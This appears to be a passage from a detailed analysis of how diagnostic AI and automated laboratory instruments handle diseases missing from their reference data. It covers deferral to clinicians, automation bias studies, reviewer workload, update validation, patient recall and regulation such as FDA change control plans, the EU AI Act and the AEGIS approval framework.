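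Rare diseases are the closest match in these data to diseases missing from a system's reference data. In Huang and colleagues' study, junior specialists' accuracy fell to 25.6% for diseases with an incidence below 1 in 100,000. PULSE showed no significant decline, but this is weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' description of it as relatively stable. PULSE's odds of a correct answer fell by an estimated 22% with each step in rarity, compared with 31% for the junior specialists. PULSE also gave only one answer per case, while the comparison group had five junior specialists, so a real decline in PULSE's accuracy was harder to detect.

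For a disease missing from the reference data, the cost calculation instead favors handing the case to doctors. Suppose the system gives the wrong name every time and doctors still err on 64% of cases. The total is 100 units if the system releases its results and 68 if it hands the cases over (4 for the handover and 64 for the doctors' errors). Handover is therefore better by 32 units, even though the doctors are usually wrong. It is worse only when they err on more than 96% of cases. MAI-DxO's results support letting an AI diagnose well-documented diseases, but they give little reason to stop returning results that an audit has marked as suspect.

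Gaps in the instrument's reference library are also a reason to give the reviewer a language model to consult. The model isn't limited to the instrument's species list, and its training data may include the description of a species that the library lacks.

### How a wrong answer influences the reviewer

A clinician who sees a system's answer may find it hard to disbelieve, even with evidence against it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient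 recovered.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
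| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians were almost exactly right about the drug in the "low sensitivity" group but overrated it in the "high sensitivity" group. They treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which helps explain the error because it left only about three untreated patients for comparison. A laboratory that trusts a result has the same problem, because it never runs the second test that would expose an error.

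The second experiment is more worrying because the physicians came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. But the task was artificial and concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label was a reasonable way to start, since the disease was invented and the physicians had no other information. The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a human source, so they cannot show whether physicians trust an AI more than they would a colleague.

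*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes more encouraging research, in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more often. Physicians may resist bad advice by drawing on what they already know about a disease, which would explain both results. They have little such knowledge in a novel case, so Vinas and colleagues' study of an invented disease may be a better guide to those cases.

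Physicians do overrule software in routine work. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated readings of heart tracings at a Los Angeles hospital with the reports that physicians signed, and found that the physicians had changed 31.3% of the readings. The rate did not rise steadily with experience. It was 24.7% among physicians with less than 15 years' experience, 41.5% among those with 16 to 23 years, and 28.4% among the most senior.

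Any change of wording counted as a change, and nobody checked whether the software or the physician was right. The overall rate of changes also fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023 as the hospital installed newer software, which could mean better readings or less careful reviewers. The records are more useful for finding particular weaknesses in the software. When it reported a suspected unspecified pacemaker failure, physicians deleted the phrase 90.3% of the time. A finding that reviewers nearly always reject is a good candidate for a case-level trigger.

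### Whether to show the reviewer the system's answer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi and colleagues found that people doing a wildlife conservation task became more accurate when they learned that the system had deferred a case but did not see its prediction.

Huang and colleagues' newer experiment compared two ways of showing reviewers PULSE's answer. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then revised their diagnoses after reading the answer. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the answer from the start. The experiment did not test what happens when reviewers never see the answer.

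| | Answer shown after a first diagnosis | Answer shown from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' accuracy | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–59.8% |
| Residents' accuracy | not tested | 48.8–62.2% |
| Specialists' correlation with PULSE | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 |

Doctors who committed to a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's answer ended up closer to it than the other group did, although committing first might be expected to keep them more independent. The groups were tiny and contained different people, so personal habits could explain much of the difference. The five specialists who diagnosed first corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing PULSE's answer, and all five improved overall.

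A reviewer's first diagnosis is still worth recording, because it shows what they thought before seeing the system's answer. The hospital should store it separately from the final diagnosis. Otherwise, agreement between the reviewer and the system will look like independent confirmation even if the reviewer changed their diagnosis after seeing the system's answer.

Reference lag complicates Bondi and colleagues' finding, because a wrong name can be the best clue. A microbiologist who knows that an old VITEK 2 reported "*C. haemulonii*" has a strong reason to suspect *C. auris*, and hiding the name would remove that reason. When a rule about a known gap returns a case, the reviewer should see the name together with the warning about it. When a case is returned because the system's result was uncertain, it is probably better to withhold the result until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

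Reviewers can also influence the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 journal cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. They compared each model's list of diagnoses with and without notes from a simulated clinician who had not considered the correct diagnosis. The notes made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to list the correct diagnosis. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

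A reviewer who consults an AI should give it the findings first and ask for its list of possible diagnoses before mentioning a favoured one. It makes sense to withhold the name the instrument produced until then too. If the reviewer has to include an opinion, it helps to say it is uncertain. In three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, such prompts recovered the lost accuracy.

### Responsibility for the final diagnosis

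Clinicians might also review a case more or less carefully depending on who they are told will be held responsible for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed results from the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination and rated their confidence. They then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and explanation, and could change their own diagnosis if the two differed.

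| Group | Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No special instruction | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full | The physician bears all of it | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal | Physician and AI developers share it equally | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | Reminders of accountability appear when physician and AI disagree | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group got about one more case in eight right than the control group, with a plausible range of 4 to 21 percentage points. Making physicians fully responsible had almost no effect on accuracy, which is a problem for hospitals that rely on a policy that the doctor is always accountable.

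The groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's answer, so the differences arose when physicians revised their diagnoses. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the others, but accuracy fell in the equal group and rose in the dynamic group. Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility makes people less vigilant, but they did not measure this. The equal group's drop in accuracy could also be due to chance, although its overconfidence probably was not.

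Each group had only 24 physicians, and the written examination cases involved no risk to patients and little time pressure. The physicians also knew which responsibility rule applied to them. Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore the reminders after months of use.

For reference lag, the main weakness is that the reminder appears only when the physician and the AI disagree. If a disease is unknown to both, they may agree on a wrong diagnosis, and no reminder appears. A hospital could instead show the reminder whenever a lag trigger returns a case, even if the reviewer agrees with the system. The experiment did not test that version.

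### When the reviewer's accuracy changes during a shift

Chow's rule and basic learning to defer give the clinician a fixed accuracy, but people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their November 2026 method makes the deferral rule depend on time:

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

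This rule differs from the earlier one only in the subscript t, which marks a case's place in the day's sequence. The clinician's chance of being right can now vary during the day, while the system's chance stays fixed for a given case.

Suppose a clinician gets 6% of cases wrong in the morning and 12% wrong late in the shift. At the earlier costs, the chance of system error that justifies a handover rises from 10% to 16%. A case with a 13% chance of system error therefore goes to the clinician in the morning but stays with the system late in the shift.

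The method estimates the clinician's current accuracy from the typical pattern in its training data and from whether the clinician got recent returned cases right. It gets no feedback about the clinician from cases the system keeps, so a system that rarely returns cases may not detect that the clinician's accuracy has recovered.

Mou and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist. They based the radiologist's accuracy over a working week on published data about tired trainees, then exaggerated the changes to make differences between methods easier to see. Average AUROC was 0.792 with a fixed rule, 0.837 with separate settings for each part of the day, and 0.836 with the version that also used feedback. In a separate test with everyday photographs, removing the feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. If a clinician's day follows a regular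 pattern, a hospital may get most of the benefit from a simple timetable of settings.

The method could do harm if applied to suspect results. It assumes that the diagnostic task doesn't change, so it gives the system more work in the evening using error estimates that reference lag may have made worthless. Results that a lag trigger returns should be exempt from the method. When the reviewer is tired and the patient can safely wait, the laboratory can hold the result until morning.

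### Time, priority and practice

Suppose a laboratory processes 400 cases a day, each returned case takes 12 minutes to review, and staff have 8 hours a day for reviews. They can then review 40 cases a day, or 10% of the total.

| Share returned | Cases a day | Hours of work | Daily growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 32 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 14% | 56 | 11.2 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 40 |

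The 14% row matches the targeted rule in the 1,000-case example, which sent clinicians every result naming the missing species' relative. Even that rule would overload this laboratory unless it returned fewer cases of other kinds.

After five days at 20%, 200 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait five working days if staff take them in order. If the share then falls back to 8%, staff can reduce the backlog by only eight cases a day, so clearing it will take 25 working days.

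An 8% share leaves less spare time than it seems to, because novel cases take longer than average. If one in ten of the 32 cases takes an hour, the day's work rises from 6.4 hours to about nine.

When staff can't review everything, they should start with the cases where an hour of work prevents the most harm. Using the earlier costs and a 6% error rate for clinicians:

- A suspect name that is wrong 40% of the time is worth 100 × (0.40 − 0.06) = 34 units per review.
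- A familiar case with a 12% chance of error is worth 100 × (0.12 − 0.06) = 6 units.
- An *Aspergillus* result with a 30% chance of error is worth 20 × (0.30 − 0.06) = 4.8 units if the wrong species would hardly change the treatment.

Even if the suspect name takes a full hour to resolve, it ranks slightly ahead of five familiar cases, which together are worth 30 units. Urgency can change the order, because a result is much less useful if it arrives after the doctor has chosen a treatment. For cases that staff will never reach, the laboratory should decide in advance what to report, such as the genus without the species.

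These harm values are guesses, because the research on reviewers doesn't measure how handovers affect patients. Vinas and colleagues, Liu and Wu, and Huang and colleagues all used fictitious or written cases, and Mou and colleagues simulated their clinicians. The delays in tuberculosis treatment in KwaZulu-Natal show the harm from missed resistance, but not how much of it a prompt handover would have prevented. Microsoft has announced a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care. The study has no results yet, and it is meant to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions, so even if successful it would not show whether handovers prompted by outdated reference data improve patients' health.

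Reviewers also need enough practice. If a gap in the library produces 12 suspect isolates a year and six microbiologists share them, each sees two. If two people review them all, each sees six, though the laboratory then needs cover for holidays. Among the junior specialists in Huang and colleagues' study, those with more months of practice tended to be more accurate. This is a comparison between different people, so it doesn't show that anyone loses skill without practice, but the risk is plausible when software handles nearly all the routine work.

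A laboratory can give its reviewers more practice by adding unlabelled isolates of known identity to the queue, much as Belgium's health institute did in its survey. The answers also let the laboratory estimate how often its reviewers are wrong, an estimate that Chow's rule requires and few laboratories have.

### What the handover note should contain

A reviewer who receives only "*C. haemulonii*, please check" has to reconstruct why the result came back. A short note can save that time. For the yeast from intensive care, it might read:

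| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Yeast from blood, patient in intensive care; no thread-like cells on cornmeal agar |
| Reason for return | This software version can report *C. auris* as *C. haemulonii* |
| Test that would settle it | Ribosomal DNA sequencing, or mass spectrometry with a library that contains *C. auris* |
| Reference version | VITEK 2, software 7.01, which has no entry for *C. auris* |
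| Nearest matches | *C. haemulonii* (reported), *C. duobushaemulonii* |

The finding should include raw values, because a reviewer can learn much more from a chlamydia signal of 23 units than from "negative". It should also include any bench results that the system ignored, such as the coagulase result in the cow study.

What the reviewer does next depends on why the system returned the case. In tuberculosis sequencing, for example, Unknown and Fail results call for different tests, but a reviewer who saw only a general label such as "low confidence" couldn't tell them apart. Knowing which version of the reference data the system used also helps the reviewer avoid a second test whose reference data have the same gap.

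If the hospital can't run the test that would settle the case, the note should name a laboratory that can and say how long results usually take. Sometimes no test will produce a name, as with the 12 Japanese *Pseudomonas* isolates from undescribed species. A reviewer could still have reported "*Pseudomonas*, no known species" with susceptibility results to help the doctor choose a drug. The laboratory's software has to accept that answer, because a reviewer who can only pick from its list of names would have to choose a wrong one.

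## Updating the reference data and giving cases back to the system

A microbiologist can report an isolate as "no known species", but every later isolate of that species will also need a microbiologist's review until somebody adds the species to the reference library. Laboratories won't want to fund these reviews indefinitely, but stopping them too soon is risky because an update can fill only part of the gap in the library, and staff are likely to trust the new version more than the old one.

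### The steps from handover back to release

A laboratory can give cases back to the system in roughly this order:

1. Confirm the gap with a method that has different reference data, and find the cause. Disagreement between two tests is not enough. Most of the extra positives that England found by retesting were probably weak samples of ordinary chlamydia, not variants.
2. Update the reference data, or get the manufacturer to do it.
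3. Test the update on confirmed cases of the new kind and on old cases that the system used to get right.
4. Release results for a limited class, such as one reported name or one drug, and keep returning the rest.
5. Watch that class with more expert checks than usual.
6. Retire the temporary trigger once the checks support it.
7. Look back at reports issued while the gap was open, and contact patients whose results were probably wrong.

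Looking back often takes longest, but it can start as soon as a reliable second test exists.

Testing the updated system on new cases requires many isolates. If the system names n isolates of the new species without a mistake, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 31% for eight isolates and 18% for 15. Getting it below 10%, the threshold for release in the earlier example, takes 29 isolates with no mistakes, or 46 with one.

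Breakpoint updates are easier because the measurement stays the same and only its interpretation changes. CLSI suggests testing 10 to 15 isolates per drug when the FDA has cleared the new breakpoint for the instrument, and 30 when it has not. If the manufacturer has not changed the test panel, it may be enough to check that the interpretations in patients' reports are correct.

### What VITEK 2 version 8.01 fixed

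The formula for n isolates is valid only if they are a fair sample of what the laboratory will receive. The VITEK 2 update that added *C. auris* is a case where they were not. In *Identification of Candida auris by Use of the Updated Vitek 2 Yeast Identification System*, the source of the 52% success rate mentioned earlier, three hospital laboratories tested the update on 35 isolates of *C. auris* and nine of its close relatives. On average, the system could not distinguish between *C. auris* and two other species for 27% of the *C. auris* isolates, and it misidentified 21%.

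VITEK 2 correctly identified 52% of isolates on average, but its accuracy differed sharply between branches of the species. It identified every South American isolate, only 7% of the ten African ones and none of the East Asian ones. (The overall figure implies that it got about three-quarters of the remaining 13 right.) A hospital that saw only South American strains could have tested the update on its own isolates, found no errors and retired its trigger. It would then probably have missed the first patient to arrive with an African strain.

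The update still helped with some of the isolates it failed to identify, because an undecided result can go to a person, whereas the older versions confidently reported "*C. haemulonii*". After the update, 91% of the wrong names were *C. duobushaemulonii* and the rest were a joint label for that species and *C. lusitaniae*, so a trigger set only for *C. haemulonii* would have missed all of them.

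None of the nine relatives was identified as *C. auris*. A laboratory could therefore reasonably release *C. auris* results while still sending every isolate identified as *C. duobushaemulonii* for sequencing. This is a limited release of the kind described in step 4.

A newer version may still have the same gap. Before changing its rule for that version, a laboratory should ask the manufacturer for results by branch, or test isolates from each branch itself.

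### A second target for the chlamydia test

Hologic kept the old chlamydia probe and added another, which binds to a different region of the same RNA, rather than replacing the old probe with one that fits the Finnish variant. A strain now generally has to change in both places to escape detection, so the redesign also protects against many mutations that nobody has seen yet.

*Sensitivity, specificity, inclusivity and exclusivity of the updated Aptima Combo 2 assay* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of the new version on 1,004 stored patient samples. The assay detected all 170 samples that contained variants, including the Finnish variant and three others. It gave no false positives among 202 samples without chlamydia or gonorrhoea.

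The new version also missed two of 488 ordinary infections. The old version had detected both easily, with signals of 837 and 1,215 units. The new signals were 14 and 8, so the temporary rule of retesting everything from 15 to 99 would not have caught either. Too little of the two samples remained for a third test to settle the disagreement. The comparison is biased against the new version because the ordinary infections came from samples that had tested positive with the old one, so the study could not count any that only the new version detects.

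Even if both misses were real errors, they would amount to 0.4% of ordinary infections. That is a small loss in Finland, where the old test was missing many times that share. In a country with almost no variants, the gains and losses are much closer in size.

European laboratories began the temporary retesting in May and June 2019, and the evaluation of the new version appeared a year later. Unemo and colleagues write that retesting had substantially increased laboratories' workload and costs. They also want monitoring to continue after the redesign, for example by using a method with a different target to test a yearly collection of negative samples.

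### Recalling patients

Improving a test does not help patients who have already received a false negative result. In June 2019, ECDC advised countries with at least one confirmed case of the Finnish variant to consider recalling patients whose negative result had a signal of 15 units or more. Recall would be urgent in countries with larger numbers of confirmed cases and probably unnecessary in those that had looked for the variant and found none. ECDC wanted a low threshold for recall because nobody yet knew how common the variant was.

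It suggested looking back about six months at first and then adjusting for local findings. Practice varied:

- In Turku, the earliest known wrong result came from a sample taken in late June 2018, and the hospital recalled patients from the beginning of that year.
- Other Finnish districts counted back six months from the date on which they corrected their testing.
- Swedish counties had mostly chosen between three and 12 months for a different chlamydia variant, discovered in 2006. Tests had missed an estimated 8,000 infections with that variant, which had circulated for several years before anyone noticed.

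A six-month window would have missed the Finnish patient whose sample gave a signal of 23 in 2015, but a longer window is not always better. ECDC lists the duration of infection, the risk of reinfection, the cost, and the social consequences for patients and their partners as factors to consider. Someone infected three years ago may since have cleared the infection or caught it again, and a letter about it can itself cause harm.

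For other gaps, how far back the laboratory should look depends on how long a wrong result can still cause harm. A false "susceptible" matters most while the patient is taking the drug, though a doctor may consult the same report if the infection returns. A patient who unknowingly carries *C. auris* can infect others long after the original illness. In either case, the laboratory can look back only if it kept the raw values, the reported names or the isolates.

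### Who has to act

Most of the rules in this area are about updates. They say little about who should decide patients' cases before the update arrives.

Laboratories are mainly responsible for keeping breakpoints current. Under the College of American Pathologists' (CAP) *Maintaining Current Breakpoints for Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*, CAP-accredited laboratories have had to use current breakpoints since 1 January 2024. According to CLSI, US laboratories must adopt a revised breakpoint within three years of the FDA publishing its acceptance. For breakpoints the FDA accepted in early 2025, the deadline is early 2028.

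Updating starts late because CLSI may have revised a breakpoint years before the FDA accepts it, and a manufacturer cannot apply to update its instrument until then. On 29 September 2023, after lobbying by CAP and four other organisations, the FDA issued guidance on how manufacturers should update breakpoints in their device labelling. The guidance makes recommendations to manufacturers and does not require any results to be returned to people.

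A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve changes before they are needed. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the likely effect on safety. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software dates from August 2025, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*.

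Adding species to an AI system's library seems well suited to such a plan. A manufacturer can't name next year's new species but knows there will be some, so it can state in advance how many isolates, from how many branches, each new entry must identify. Other changes fit less well. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* that the plans give less structure for unplanned changes such as drift. A plan for software would also not have covered Hologic's second probe, because it changed the test's chemistry.

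The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43(4), a manufacturer that documents a planned change in advance can make it without a new conformity assessment, the EU's check before sale. The Act also requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can overrule or stop them. Hospitals and other users must suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health or safety.

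None of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that AI-enabled devices and laboratory tests remain in the high-risk category. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from another law firm, explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for these products to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the rules apply from 2 December 2027. This may change again, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device regulations the primary framework for AI-enabled devices and laboratory tests.

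*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that systems already on the market when the rules start will generally fall under the Act only if someone significantly modifies them. A routine library update probably would not count as significant, but the provision gives manufacturers a reason to avoid larger improvements to old products.

| Rule | Who acts | Update or handover |
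|---|---|---|
| CAP and the three-year limit | Laboratories | Update only |
| FDA guidance of 2023 on breakpoints | Manufacturers | Update only, as a recommendation |
| FDA change control plans | Manufacturers | Update only, and optional |
| AI Act, planned changes | Manufacturers | Update only, and optional |
| AI Act, human oversight | Manufacturers and hospitals | People must be able to take over, but the Act does not specify which cases |
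| AI Act, suspension | Hospitals and other users | Handover in effect, once they have reason to see a danger |

A laboratory can therefore comply with the three-year limit while still releasing results under an old breakpoint. If it stores MICs, a simple temporary trigger would return every result whose category changes under the new table.

### AEGIS, a procedure for approving updated models

Change control plans and the AI Act leave manufacturers to decide what evidence should allow an update. AEGIS, which a team at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet posted as a preprint in March 2026, turns this decision into explicit rules for learned models. It has three modules:

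- The dataset module sorts incoming cases. It keeps a fixed "golden" set for testing every version, and a "drifting" set of the newest cases, which later joins the training data.
- The monitoring module measures accuracy, fairness between groups of patients, and how far the newest cases differ from earlier ones.
- The decision module chooses one of four outcomes for the new version of the model. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in use.

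To demonstrate the rules, Afdideh and colleagues built a simple model for detecting sepsis from public records of 20,336 patients at one hospital. They set aside 4,067 of these patients as the golden set. The thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own:

| Output | Condition in the sepsis simulation |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version |
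| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of 34 monitored measurements have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm about the current version | Sensitivity on the newest cases below 0.65 or clearly lower than on the golden set, or more than 90% of the measurements have shifted |

The simulation ran for 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10. In each round, the team added data, retrained the model and applied the rules. They designed the data in rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular outcomes.

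| Round | Data added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary patients | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted measurements | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve | Yes |
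| 9 | Ordinary patients | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false labels and added noise | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject | Yes |

The total is eight approvals, one conditional approval, one clinical review and one rejection. Separating the alarm from the decision is the best idea in the design, because a laboratory that only checks the new version can forget to check whether the old version is still good enough.

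However, the approval in round 8 seems to contradict the stated rules. Sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's 0.723, a bigger drop than the 0.021 that sent round 7 to clinical review, so round 8 should also have gone to review under the published threshold. The extreme shift in the measurements did not prevent approval, because only a moderate shift, between 30% and 70%, makes approval conditional. A shift above 90% triggers an alarm about the old version but places no condition on the new one.

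An approved update can bring new errors, as it did in round 9. The model missed fewer patients with sepsis than in round 5 (18%, down from 25%), but it wrongly flagged more patients without sepsis (14%, up from 7%). AEGIS approved the update because specificity only had to stay above 0.60. Some hospitals would accept that trade-off, but the nurses at Michigan who reported too many sepsis alerts in 2020 might not have.

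### When the current model is failing and no replacement passes

In round 10, AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the current one. Afdideh and colleagues call this the critical state and argue that earlier frameworks could not represent it. This is also when patients most need someone other than the automated system to diagnose them.

The preprint's main text doesn't assign that job to anyone. It prescribes "regulatory escalation beyond standard rollback". In practice, the manufacturer may have to report to regulators because of the alarm, and the rejected version would need a new application in the US or a new assessment in the EU. Under "clinical review", clinicians validate a new version of the model, but round 10 skips that step because the new version has already failed. No rule requires the hospital to stop releasing the current model's answers or to send patients'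 cases to a doctor.

Returning to an older version, a standard remedy for a bad update, does not help with reference lag because older versions usually have the same gap or a larger one. The hospital needs a handover plan that takes effect as soon as the two outputs coincide. The plan should name the person who can suspend the system, the class of cases to return and the staff who will take them. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 400 cases a day, reviewing every case at 12 minutes each would take 80 hours a day, but the staff had only eight hours available. The plan therefore also has to state which cases will wait, which will go to another laboratory and which the system may still decide.

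Someone should check the data before suspending an automated system for long. In round 10, the team reversed 80% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones, and added noise to every measurement. The current model scored badly at least partly because many of the labels used to score it were wrong. A coding error in a real hospital's records could produce the same pattern even if the model still worked for patients.

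The false records also stay in the system. In the simulation, new data join the training set whatever the decision, so after round 10 the corrupted batch made up 25,000 of 48,994 training records. The next version would also learn from that batch, and new versions would probably keep failing until someone removed it. In the design described elsewhere in the preprint, experts review labels before new cases enter the training set, which should prevent this if a hospital can spare the experts.

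### Test sets that are out of date

A fixed test set makes versions easy to compare, but it reflects the patients and diseases of the time it was assembled. A test set from before 2009 would contain no *C. auris*, so adding the species could not improve a model's score. The set needs new cases whenever the reference data get new entries, and old results need new labels when a definition or breakpoint changes.

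Afdideh and colleagues' second demonstration shows the difficulty. They trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans and tested it on a golden set of 200 post-treatment scans. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. After the seventh round, when pre-surgery scans had begun to enter the training data, the model scored 0.742 on the golden set and AEGIS approved it. AEGIS rejected the next five versions because they scored lower than the approved one, between 0.698 and 0.723. Over the same period, scores on incoming pre-surgery scans rose from 0.892 to as high as 0.931.

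The rejections protected patients who had already had treatment. They may also have withheld a better model from patients awaiting surgery, though the preprint does not report how the approved version performed on those later scans. One compromise would be to use the newer model only for scans from before surgery, but AEGIS cannot release a version for only one class of scans. Its conditional approval adds monitoring but does not restrict who gets the new version.

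An automated grader can lack the same knowledge as the model it grades. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), from the UK's medical device regulator, includes NHS England's account of a simulation with a language model that summarises patients' notes. Halfway through four weeks of artificial notes, the team introduced an invented "disease X". The quality scores did not change, because the model could infer enough from the surrounding text to write a plausible summary, and the second language model that graded the summaries had no prior knowledge of the disease either.

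The scores fell only after the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes. To fix this, the team gave the model reference information about the disease, and the scores returned to normal. This is weak evidence that such an update works, because the team had to create an unnaturally severe problem before it could measure a recovery. NHS England concluded that monitoring inputs for unexpected terms and getting fast user feedback would work better than automated grading alone.

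For some diseases, there is not always a confirmed diagnosis to test an update against. Eye2Gene, a system in the same MHRA programme, predicts which gene is responsible for an inherited eye disease. Its developers report that genetic testing is inconclusive in more than 40% of cases, so for those patients nobody can tell whether an update made the prediction better or worse.

### How fast to update

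Updating quickly closes known gaps but leaves less time to find new errors. NHS England's team saw both effects when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model in its summariser. The summaries became more complete and concise but less readable, although the team had expected no measure to get worse.

A temporary trigger changes how much a laboratory gains by updating the reference data quickly. In the 1,000-case example, 20 cases belonged to a missing species and 30 to its listed relative. Returning all 50 to clinicians meant a loss of 10 units each, or 500 in total. If an update lets the system name these 50 with a 2% error rate, one error is expected. Each error is a loss of 100 units, so the update reduces the total loss by 400. Four new errors among the other 950 cases would cancel that benefit. This is an error rate of about 0.4%, the same as the share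 of ordinary infections that the redesigned chlamydia test missed.

Without a trigger, the system releases 20 wrong names in every 1,000 cases. The update removes about 19 of those errors, so it would be worth installing even if it caused a dozen new ones.

A laboratory with a working trigger can therefore take the time to test an update thoroughly, and it needs to. To be 95% confident that new errors affect fewer than 0.4% of old cases, it would have to run about 750 old cases without finding a new error. Stored measurements make this practical, because software can compare old spectra with a new library without anyone growing the cultures again. The chlamydia test, by contrast, needed leftover patient samples, which run out.

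Faster updating makes sense when no trigger can catch the errors, as with malaria tests that miss parasites without *hrp2*.
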